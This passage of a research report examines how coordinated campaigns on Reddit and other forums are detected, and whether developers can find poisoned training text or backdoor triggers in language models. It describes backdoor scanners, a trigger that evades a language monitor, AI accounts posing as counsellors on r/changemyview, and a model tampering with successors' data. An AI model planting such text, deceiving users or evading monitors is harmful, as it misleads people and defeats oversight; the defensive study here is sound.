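Most detection methods connect pairs of accounts that act alike, for example by posting the same URL within a few minutes of each other. They then look for clusters with unusually many connections. The hard part is deciding how much similarity would arise by chance.

Suppose a cycling forum gets 10,000 comments in a month, and two accounts each vote on 100 of them. If both choose at random, we would expect them to vote on 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 comment in common, and an overlap of 20 would be practically impossible. But if both users read only the 500 most prominent comments and choose at random from those, the expected overlap is 100 × 100 / 500 = 20, even without coordination.

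A null model is an assumption about what would happen by chance. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared four null models on 26 influence operations whose members were already known. Under one, a rush of people reacting to a popular post counted as normal, while under the loosest, nearly all shared timing counted as suspicious. They examined each operation separately for seven kinds of activity, such as sharing links. The operation should have been easy to detect in 36% to 84% of these cases, depending on the null model.

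A dense cluster of accounts isn't good evidence of coordination by itself. In 51 cases, the signal seemed too weak for any method to detect under the null model that allowed for each account's usual hours. A search for clusters still found a significantly dense one in 47 of those cases, but it typically contained none of the operation's accounts.

### Tests on campaigns with known members

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested a simple method on 33 campaigns, most of which Twitter had identified. They reasoned that people paid to run fake accounts usually don't care much about the cause and will cut corners, such as by posting the same text from several accounts. Their method linked two accounts if they posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if they reshared the same message within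 a minute of each other at least ten times.

On average, the method caught 74% of a campaign's accounts. In the Russian campaign aimed at American voters, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary American users who were similarly active. Campaign accounts also posted mostly during office hours. In the one grassroots campaign the researchers checked, in which Germans encouraged one another to get vaccinated, participants were about as coordinated as randomly chosen users.

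One weakness is that Twitter may have found the campaigns by looking for similar patterns, in which case its lists would leave out campaigns that behaved differently. The researchers therefore included a South Korean secret service campaign whose account names came from the agents' laptops, and found large clusters there too. But *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found little or no coordinated link sharing, in which accounts share the same links at nearly the same time, in confirmed early campaigns from China and Iran.

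Detectors trained on past campaigns often do much worse on new ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of campaign accounts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 when trained and tested on the same country's campaigns, but 0.52 to 0.55 when tested on another country's. These recorded campaigns weren't adapting to the detectors, so a campaign that did could evade them more often. The researchers' own detector, trained against simulated campaigns, scored 0.81 on unfamiliar campaigns.

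The best result on Reddit is probably too optimistic. In *ALETHEIA*, Saeed, King and Huang (2025) reported an F1 of about 0.96 using 944 accounts that Reddit had tied to a Russian campaign. They built their network outward from these accounts, adding users who had replied to them or posted the same titles. This put the campaign accounts at the centre, and the number of connections was the most useful clue for telling them from ordinary users. Someone looking for an unknown campaign would have no known accounts to build from. Only 335 of the 944 accounts had posted anything, so the method couldn't have found the other 609. Those accounts may have voted, but only Reddit would have the records.

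### How the GitHub search worked

Detecting fake GitHub stars is closer to the problem of detecting fake votes. He et al. looked for accounts acting in lockstep. They defined this as a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository got stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days. Sellers have trouble avoiding this pattern because they reuse accounts and promise quick delivery. The search used CopyCatch, which Facebook has deployed against fake likes. CopyCatch starts with one repository and repeatedly adjusts the time window to find the largest group that fits.

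Fake accounts also star well-known projects as cover, so a project with some fake stars may not have bought them. The researchers counted a repository as running a campaign only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fake stars also had to exceed 10% of its stars overall.

The method caught about four-fifths of the repositories in a known malware campaign, but its rate of false accusations is harder to measure because nobody can check whether each star is genuine. As a rough guide, the researchers looked at deletions and found that 57% of the accounts they linked to campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 3.5% of a random sample. The remaining 43% may be innocent, or GitHub may have missed them. The researchers say their evidence alone wouldn't justify banning anyone, since a ban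 would usually require private information such as network addresses.

Reddit could run the same search on its votes. With these settings, though, a comment would need at least 25 votes from the group to count, and Brennock buys only two.

### Why a 1% error rate is high

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users can still flag more ordinary accounts than coordinated ones, because ordinary users vastly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, of which 0.5% are coordinated, and its detector catches 90% of those. It would flag 450 coordinated accounts and 995 ordinary ones.

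| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Ordinary accounts | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

Of the 1,445 flagged accounts, only 450, or 31%, are coordinated. If b is the share of accounts that are coordinated, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary accounts that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is correct is

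rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The same formula shows why published tests can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Schoch and colleagues compared the Russian campaign with an equally large group of ordinary users, so b was 50%. If a detector catches 80% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, about 99% of the accounts it flags are coordinated when b is 50%, but only about 29% are when b is 0.5%.

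For nine out of ten flags to be correct in the example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 2,000. Adding a second check can achieve similar accuracy if it uses independent evidence, such as device data when the first check used timing. If the second check also flags 90% of the coordinated accounts and 1% of the ordinary ones it examines, 405 coordinated accounts and about ten ordinary ones remain flagged. Nearly 98% of those flags are correct, but the forum misses 95 coordinated accounts instead of 50. Reddit's private data makes this kind of second check possible.

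### Reddit's enforcement in 2026

In March 2026, Reddit said it was removing around 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone had seen them, according to CyberInsider. It also announced that it would ask suspicious accounts to prove that a human was behind them, and would restrict those that couldn't. PPC Land describes these checks as rare and targeted. An "[App]" label for permitted bots began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

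Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in June that the site was revoking nearly two million votes and blocking up to 23 million views of spam a day (PPC Land, 2026). In July, Reddit published the figure of about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, which covers the first quarter. The company also said that users were seeing 20% less spam, compared with a year earlier according to Bloomberg, but with the previous three months according to Engadget. Much of the work still falls to volunteer moderators, who made more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

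These figures don't show how much spam Reddit missed. If the 25,000 items were 90% of all spam, about 2,800 a day got through, but if they were 10%, 225,000 did. An increase in removals could come from more spam or from better detection. Bloomberg reports that Reddit mainly credits better detection, which means that it was missing more before. The vote figure has the same problem, and without the total number of votes, we can't calculate the share that Reddit revoked.

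The overlap between two separate detection methods would give a better estimate of how many fake accounts go undetected. Suppose automated systems find 1,000 fake accounts, moderators find 600, and 300 are on both lists. The systems caught half of the accounts that the moderators found, so they probably caught about half of all fake accounts, which puts the total near 2,000. Together the two methods found 1,300, so about 700 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because the same careful accounts are likely to escape both methods. Reddit's published figures don't allow this calculation.

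Researchers can also run fake accounts themselves to see how many go undetected. The Thinkst researchers did this, and moderators found only 20 of their 50 accounts. A later experiment used a similar method, though it was not designed to test detection.

### The r/changemyview experiment

University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 because the researchers told them, and they informed the subreddit's users that April. Engadget later wrote, incorrectly, that the researchers "were caught".

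The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. Over about four months from November 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the accounts claimed false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed the other user's age, gender and politics from past posts. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote them.

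The moderators listed 13 of the accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others. Reddit's systems had therefore caught part of the operation, but those removals didn't lead the moderators to the rest.

The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

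The experiment was harder to detect than most advertising campaigns would be. It averaged about 14 comments a day, each written for a particular discussion, and its accounts argued for many different positions, whereas Brennock's accounts would keep mentioning the same lock. Still, the experiment posted 1,700 comments, about two-thirds of the 2,600 that Brennock would need to match the amount of text in the backdoor experiment's 250 documents. A campaign of roughly that size can stay up for months if its comments read well, but comments containing that backdoor's random tokens would not.

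### The hardest campaigns to catch

Small campaigns leave too little evidence to be detected. Iannucci and colleagues calculated how strong the evidence must be to detect a group of a given size. They score each pair of accounts by how unlikely its shared timing is under the null model. Unrelated pairs average zero, and a pair whose timing would arise by chance once in 20 times scores about 2. A group's signal is the average score of its pairs. The table applies their formulas to groups hidden among 10,000 accounts.

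| Accounts in the group | No method is reliable below | Fast methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Below the first threshold, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the group is at least 34%, even with unlimited computing power. The average signal in the 26 operations was 0.73 under the null model that allowed for each account's usual hours. At that strength, a group of 200 would be easy to detect, and a group of ten would be impossible to detect. A group of 50 would fall in between, and finding it could require checking an impractical number of combinations. The formulas are approximations that work best for large populations, and real signals varied widely.

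Combining several kinds of evidence helps. In theory, using M independent and equally strong kinds divides each threshold by √M, so four kinds would lower the first threshold for ten accounts from 1.24 to 0.62. The gain was smaller in the 26 operations, partly because most pairs of accounts coordinated in only one or two ways. That test used public activity, but Reddit could add data on devices and network addresses, which might help more.

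Older accounts are also more likely to survive. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that were active in Japanese-language discussions on X, and found that X had suspended 96.8% of them. The suspended accounts were newer than the survivors and posted on more rigid schedules. They also had shorter lifespans, though suspension itself may explain some of that. The suspension rate doesn't show how long the accounts were active before X suspended them.

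Real people who are paid to post, such as someone praising Brennock from a long-standing personal account, can pass a human check without deceiving anyone. Huffman wrote that Reddit wants to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) looked for sudden changes in how accounts behave and found only small differences between campaign and ordinary accounts in some Venezuelan and Ugandan operations. Those operations' use of real people may be one reason.

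Sincere volunteers are the most awkward case, because it isn't clear that a forum should remove them. *Trend Alert* (2021) describes organisers in India who directed supporters to promote chosen messages on Twitter. The campaigns were centrally run and looked like astroturfing, but many participants sincerely supported the cause. Brennock could likewise ask satisfied customers to recommend its locks, and each would be giving an honest opinion. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that ordinary political communities also show some of the coordination seen in state campaigns, and argues that a detector that gives only yes-or-no answers will therefore flag too many people.

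Such errors may also affect one side of an argument more than the other. *TeleTwin* (2026) tests detectors on simulated campaigns on the messaging service Telegram. It sets each detector to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, then measures how many ordinary channels of each political perspective the detector wrongly flags. A forum would need a similar test before it banned accounts for acting together.

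### Does removal come before the copy?

For a training set, it also matters when a forum finds a campaign. If a comment is removed at an average rate of r times a day and copied at a rate of c, and both happen at random moments, the chance that someone copies it first is

c / (c + r).

The table uses invented rates for a crawler that visits about once a month and a licensed feed that copies new comments about once an hour.

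| Average time until removal | Monthly crawler copies it first | Hourly feed copies it first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 day | 3% | 96% |
| 10 days | 25% | 99.6% |

Moderation therefore protects crawled datasets much better than it protects live feeds. Engadget reports that Reddit now acts less than five seconds after it detects a violation, but detecting coordination can take much longer. A lockstep search can't find accounts until they have acted together many times, and by then their first comments may have been online for weeks. Bloomberg describes planted posts that ChatGPT cited within a day. Reddit later removed them, too late to prevent retrieval but perhaps early enough to keep them out of a training set.

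A licensee can correct its copy before training begins if it learns of the removal. Reddit's public content policy, introduced in 2024, requires its partners to respect users' deletions and Reddit's own removals. Reddit hasn't said how quickly they must do so, or whether anyone checks. A company that scrapes Reddit without a licence has made no such promise.

Archives are harder to correct because nobody controls all the copies. The Pushshift archive that Saeed and colleagues used contains 600 million posts and five billion comments from 2015 to 2020. A dataset builder can leave out comments that the archive marks as removed, as Dolma's developers did, but the archive won't record a removal that happened after it last copied the comment. If Reddit published a list of accounts from an old campaign, someone would have to delete those accounts' comments from each archived copy. Fake votes would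 be even harder to undo, since an archived score doesn't show which accounts voted.

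## Can model developers find planted text or limit its effect?

Developers can make a forum campaign harder to carry out, but no published method reliably finds planted opinions in a training set or a finished model. Backdoors are somewhat easier to search for, because a trigger can leave traces inside a model that an ordinary preference does not. Developers can run some of the most promising checks before training, but these checks need information that is rarely kept with the text.

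### What a training set leaves out

Training text usually has no author, date or score attached, so a developer has even less evidence of coordination than someone reading the forum. Forty planted comments praising Brennock locks would look the same as forty honest reviews of a good lock.

Filters usually check each text separately, which makes a campaign harder to detect. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned image captions, points out that existing filters assess samples one at a time, although poisoning depends on the combined effect of many.

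Removing the texts that a model predicts worst doesn't solve the problem either. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned, and removed the half that the model predicted worst. This eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half the data at random. The poisoned examples taught the model to refuse requests, and the researchers suspect these examples were easy to predict because the model had already learned how to refuse. Fluent praise for a bicycle lock would probably be easy to predict too.

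A developer who kept an author code and a date with each comment could limit how many comments by one author on one subject enter the training set, or look for accounts that keep appearing in the same threads. If the forum later banned a campaign's accounts, the developer could delete those accounts' comments before the next training run.

Storing this information takes little space, since a 24-byte author code and date would add about 3% to a 700-character comment. Privacy is a bigger concern, because an author code links everything that one person has posted, perhaps including questions about their health or debts. Developers could reduce the risk by using random codes and storing them separately from the text. Even with complete records, a ring of two or three accounts would probably escape notice, as it does on the forum itself.

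### Treating comments differently from the page around them

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation pipelines, but they didn't test any of them.

One proposal is to separate comments from the main text during extraction, then remove them or filter them on their own. A planted comment could then no longer pass the filter just because it appears under a good article. Removing the comments from a blog post still leaves the article, but removing them from a forum thread may leave nothing.

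It is hard to say how much useful knowledge a developer would lose by dropping forums. The Olmo 3 trial described earlier found that quiz questions based on Reddit improved academic knowledge, but that is weak evidence about the value of ordinary threads. The loss is probably greatest on topics where forum users are the main source, such as how a particular lock holds up after three winters, and a test of academic knowledge wouldn't measure that loss.

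Graf and colleagues also suggest marking down pages that let people post without an account. Olmo 3's developers repeat their best pages up to seven times, so they could apply a mild version of this by using pages that allow such posts only once. An attacker with comments on top-ranked pages would then need up to seven times as many comments to plant the same amount of text. However, the honest articles on those pages would also be used only once, and Reddit would be unaffected because it requires an account.

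The remaining proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. This works well for old blog posts, where a comment about locks that appears twelve years after the article is suspicious. The developer could then use the earlier copy, whereas Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the most recent near-identical copy. The check misses comments on pages too new to have an earlier copy. On an active forum, nearly every thread gains comments between crawls, so the check would flag almost all of them.

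For forums, a waiting period might work better. Suppose moderators take ten days on average to remove the planted comments they eventually find, with removals at random times. After 30 days, e⁻³, or about 5%, of those comments would still be up. A developer who collected only comments at least 30 days old would avoid the other 95%, but the data would be slightly older and would still include planted comments that moderators never find.

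### Reworded copies

Deduplication is poor at catching posts that say the same thing in different words. Searches for near-duplicates often compare the short word sequences in two texts. "My Brennock held up through two winters of commuting" and "Two winters of commuting and the Brennock still looks new" contain 13 different three-word sequences between them and share two, or 15%. A filter that removes texts with at least 80% of these sequences in common would keep both.

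A developer could instead group texts by meaning and keep only a few from each group. This would group the two sentences above with every honest comment saying that a Brennock lasted well. The training set would then no longer show whether two people or 2,000 held an opinion, which is often useful to know.

Counting claims would be less destructive than deleting them. A language model could record which product each text recommends, however the text is worded, and the developer could look for sudden increases. If Brennock went from two recommendations a month to 40 without a new product or any news coverage, someone could read the comments and check who wrote them. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, having a model read 100 billion tokens of midtraining data would cost $10,000, compared with $590,000 for 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data. It makes sense to start with midtraining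 data because it would cost less to check and a planted text makes up a larger share of it.

This kind of count works only if the planted text mentions its subject. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference planted in fine-tuning data could survive 11 defences applied to the data. In most of their tests, however, the attacker supplied the whole dataset, which no forum user could do.

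### A vote rule that ten accounts can't beat

Developers who use votes can choose a rule that a small ring of accounts can't beat with its own votes. In some preference data, the higher-scoring of two answers gets the "better" label. Ten accounts can upvote one answer and downvote the other, which changes the gap between the scores by 20 points. If the developer uses only pairs with a gap of more than 20, those ten accounts can't get the "better" label for an answer that honest voters scored lower than or equal to the other, though eleven could. In general, requiring a gap of more than 2k points protects against k accounts.

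The drawback of this protection is that it also discards many honest pairs. If the forum could detect that the ten accounts vote together and counted them as one voter, the accounts could change the gap by only 2, so requiring a gap of more than 2 would be enough. The table applies both rules to the four comments about sugar in recipes from the earlier discussion of vote labels.

| Votes for the two comments | Gap | Used if the gap must exceed 20 | Used if the gap must exceed 2 |
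|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 92 | Yes | Yes |
| 101 and 14 | 87 | Yes | Yes |
| 101 and 15 | 86 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 and 9 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 14 and 9 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 15 and 14 | 1 | No | No |

Counting a ring as one voter keeps five of the six pairs instead of three. It would also make a minimum score more effective. A new comment starts at 1, so counting ten fake upvotes as one would give it a score of 2, below Dolma's minimum of 3. Without voter records, the comment would score 11, and the developer would have to raise the minimum to 12 to exclude it, which would also exclude most honest comments.

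The guarantee covers only the ring's own votes. If real users follow early fake votes, the gap could pass 20 even if the ring has no more than ten accounts. The ring could also shrink a gap produced by honest votes until the developer discards a correct label. Only the forum has records of who voted for what, so Reddit or Stack Overflow would have to calculate the adjusted scores before selling them. Such an adjustment would also reduce the influence of friends or club members who honestly vote alike.

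Other rules would make a campaign harder but wouldn't guarantee protection. A forum could count only votes from accounts with a year of ordinary activity, which would rule out the cheapest fake accounts but also ignore votes from real newcomers. A developer could also cap how many pairs one comment can appear in. In Stanford's dataset, a comment can appear in as many as 49. With a cap of five, a campaign would need about ten times as many winning comments to produce the same number of pairs.

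### Tracing an answer to its training text

If a chatbot recommends Brennock for no obvious reason, its developer can look for the text responsible. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and its full training data, including midtraining and post-training data. It searches trillions of tokens in real time and works with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tool needs access to all the training data, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also misses claims the model has paraphrased, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

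Influence functions try to measure cause. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular text. The estimate for a training text z and an answer q is

influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a text. H describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change. A training text gets a high score if learning from it would make the answer more likely.

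Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores identify the right text. To test facts, they trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model got the fact right, the removed sentences were probably its source, and a good method should rank them near the top. At best, such sentences made up 35% of the top ten results in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. With the most consistent method overall, two-thirds of the top ten results for Wikipedia mentioned only one part of the fact.

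The method did better on some rules of grammar, where up to 86% of its top ten results were correct, but a planted claim about a lock is more like a fact than a grammar rule. The experiment also showed that it is hard to remove a fact by deleting its obvious sources. Leaving out the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on these facts by less than four percentage points, partly because a model can also guess from related text.

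These models were small, with at most about 350 million parameters, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers searched a sample of only about five million sentences, yet the project took 1,730 hours of graphics processor time. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which texts supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 results only 30–55% of the time. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the developers of a model called Steerling found the full calculation impractical at their scale. They search for similar text instead, without claiming that it caused the answer.

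If the brand name is unusual, an ordinary keyword search would probably find the comments sooner than tracing would. Tracing also can't establish that the comments were planted, because that again requires knowing who wrote them and when. It can start only after somebody notices a suspicious answer from the model.

### Searching for hidden triggers

A developer looking for a backdoor doesn't know which phrase triggers it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that finds likely triggers and doesn't require advance knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner relies partly on memorisation, since backdoored models tend to repeat the text used to poison them when prompted in certain ways. A trigger also changes how the model distributes its attention across the prompt, and often makes its output more predictable. Part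 of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It identified 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the response varies. The test backdoors came from fine-tuning, which trains a model intensively on the poisoned examples. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of others might memorise them less, leaving the scanner less to detect.

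In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a trusted one. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behavior, the two models should still differ when they process the trigger or similar text. They then rank 518 groups of test prompts by the size of the difference, so that a person can read the most suspicious ones.

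They tried this on several models, most with about 7 billion parameters. One had learned to quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Its top ten groups scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The score was only 0.32 for a model that gave slanted answers to policy questions from users who claimed to work for the federal government. They included a few groups of test prompts that were close to a trigger because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. The method might therefore do worse with a less complete collection.

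The comparison takes about as much compute as a short round of fine-tuning, but it requires a clean model. This is a problem when forums are poisoned, because two developers who trained on the same threads may have picked up the same planted text. The text would then affect both models in similar ways, so comparing them would show little difference.

Research on triggers planted in pretraining is less advanced. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, planted harmless triggers that make the models switch language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French. Tests of the model's internal activity still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking for signs of French would have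 missed the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers could suppress the switch by turning off selected internal features, but they already knew what the triggers were.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year or subject, are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

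### Testing for a changed preference

Belief manipulation has no trigger to find, so a developer has to ask the model about the subject itself. The paired test that Graf and colleagues used for Citroen and Renault is a good starting point. It requires comparison with an unpoisoned model, because even that model may slightly prefer one brand.

The effect of planted text can be much easier to detect before instruction tuning than after it. In the largest model tested, tuning cut the shift from 11.2 points to 2.3 at the lowest poison rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the larger shift at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 300 independent answers from each model. Detecting the smaller shift would take about 7,400 from each. Developers should therefore test both before and after tuning. Outsiders often can't test before tuning because many companies release only the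 finished model.

Testing many brands creates false alarms. If a developer checked 10,000 pairs of brands at the 5% significance level, about 500 would appear to have changed by chance. Some of the real changes would be legitimate, as when a company recalls a faulty lock. The developer would need to pick out the largest changes, repeat those tests with new questions, and search the training data for an explanation. The tests would still miss any campaign about something that isn't on the developer's list.

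These tests would miss a backdoor, and a trigger scanner is unlikely to find a mild preference for Brennock. Nobody appears to have published a test of brand preferences or planted claims across successive versions of a commercial model.

### What developers disclose

A commercial developer may publish little about these checks. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, has one sentence on data cleaning, which mentions "deduplication and classification" without describing what the classifiers look for. The section also says that the company's crawler follows robots.txt and doesn't access pages that require a login.

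The card is more than 200 pages long, and its table of contents lists tests of political even-handedness and election integrity, which might detect a campaign that shifted the model's politics. The table has no heading for brand preferences or poisoned web text, and the headings under "Training data review" concern other problems, such as models that lie or exploit flaws in their training tasks.

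The cards for neighbouring versions seem similar. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the training section of the November card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary", which suggests little had changed.

Anthropic's risk reports deal with more serious dangers than a preference for one lock. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and the argument takes up a page at most. In a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists poisoned training data as a danger, but the danger it describes is the model itself tampering with its successors' data.

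A company that publishes no details about its checks may still run them, and it may have good reasons to keep them private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the data and the filters for its Olmo models, so anyone can search the data for planted text. But an attacker can also test comments on the filters before posting them. Such testing didn't help in the trial by Graf and colleagues, but those filters weren't designed to catch poisoned text. A developer who built a filter for that purpose would have more reason to keep it secret.
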